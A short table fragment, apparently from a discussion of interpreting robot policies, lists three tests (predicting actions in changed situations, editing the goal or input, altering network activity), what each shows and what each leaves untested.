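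| Predict actions in changed situations | The explanation tells an observer how the policy will respond | Changes that nobody tried, and observers with different abilities |
| Move the goal or edit the policy's input | The goal or that input affects the robot's actions | How the network uses the information |
| Change the network's activity | That activity can direct the behaviour | Whether the unaltered policy normally works this way |
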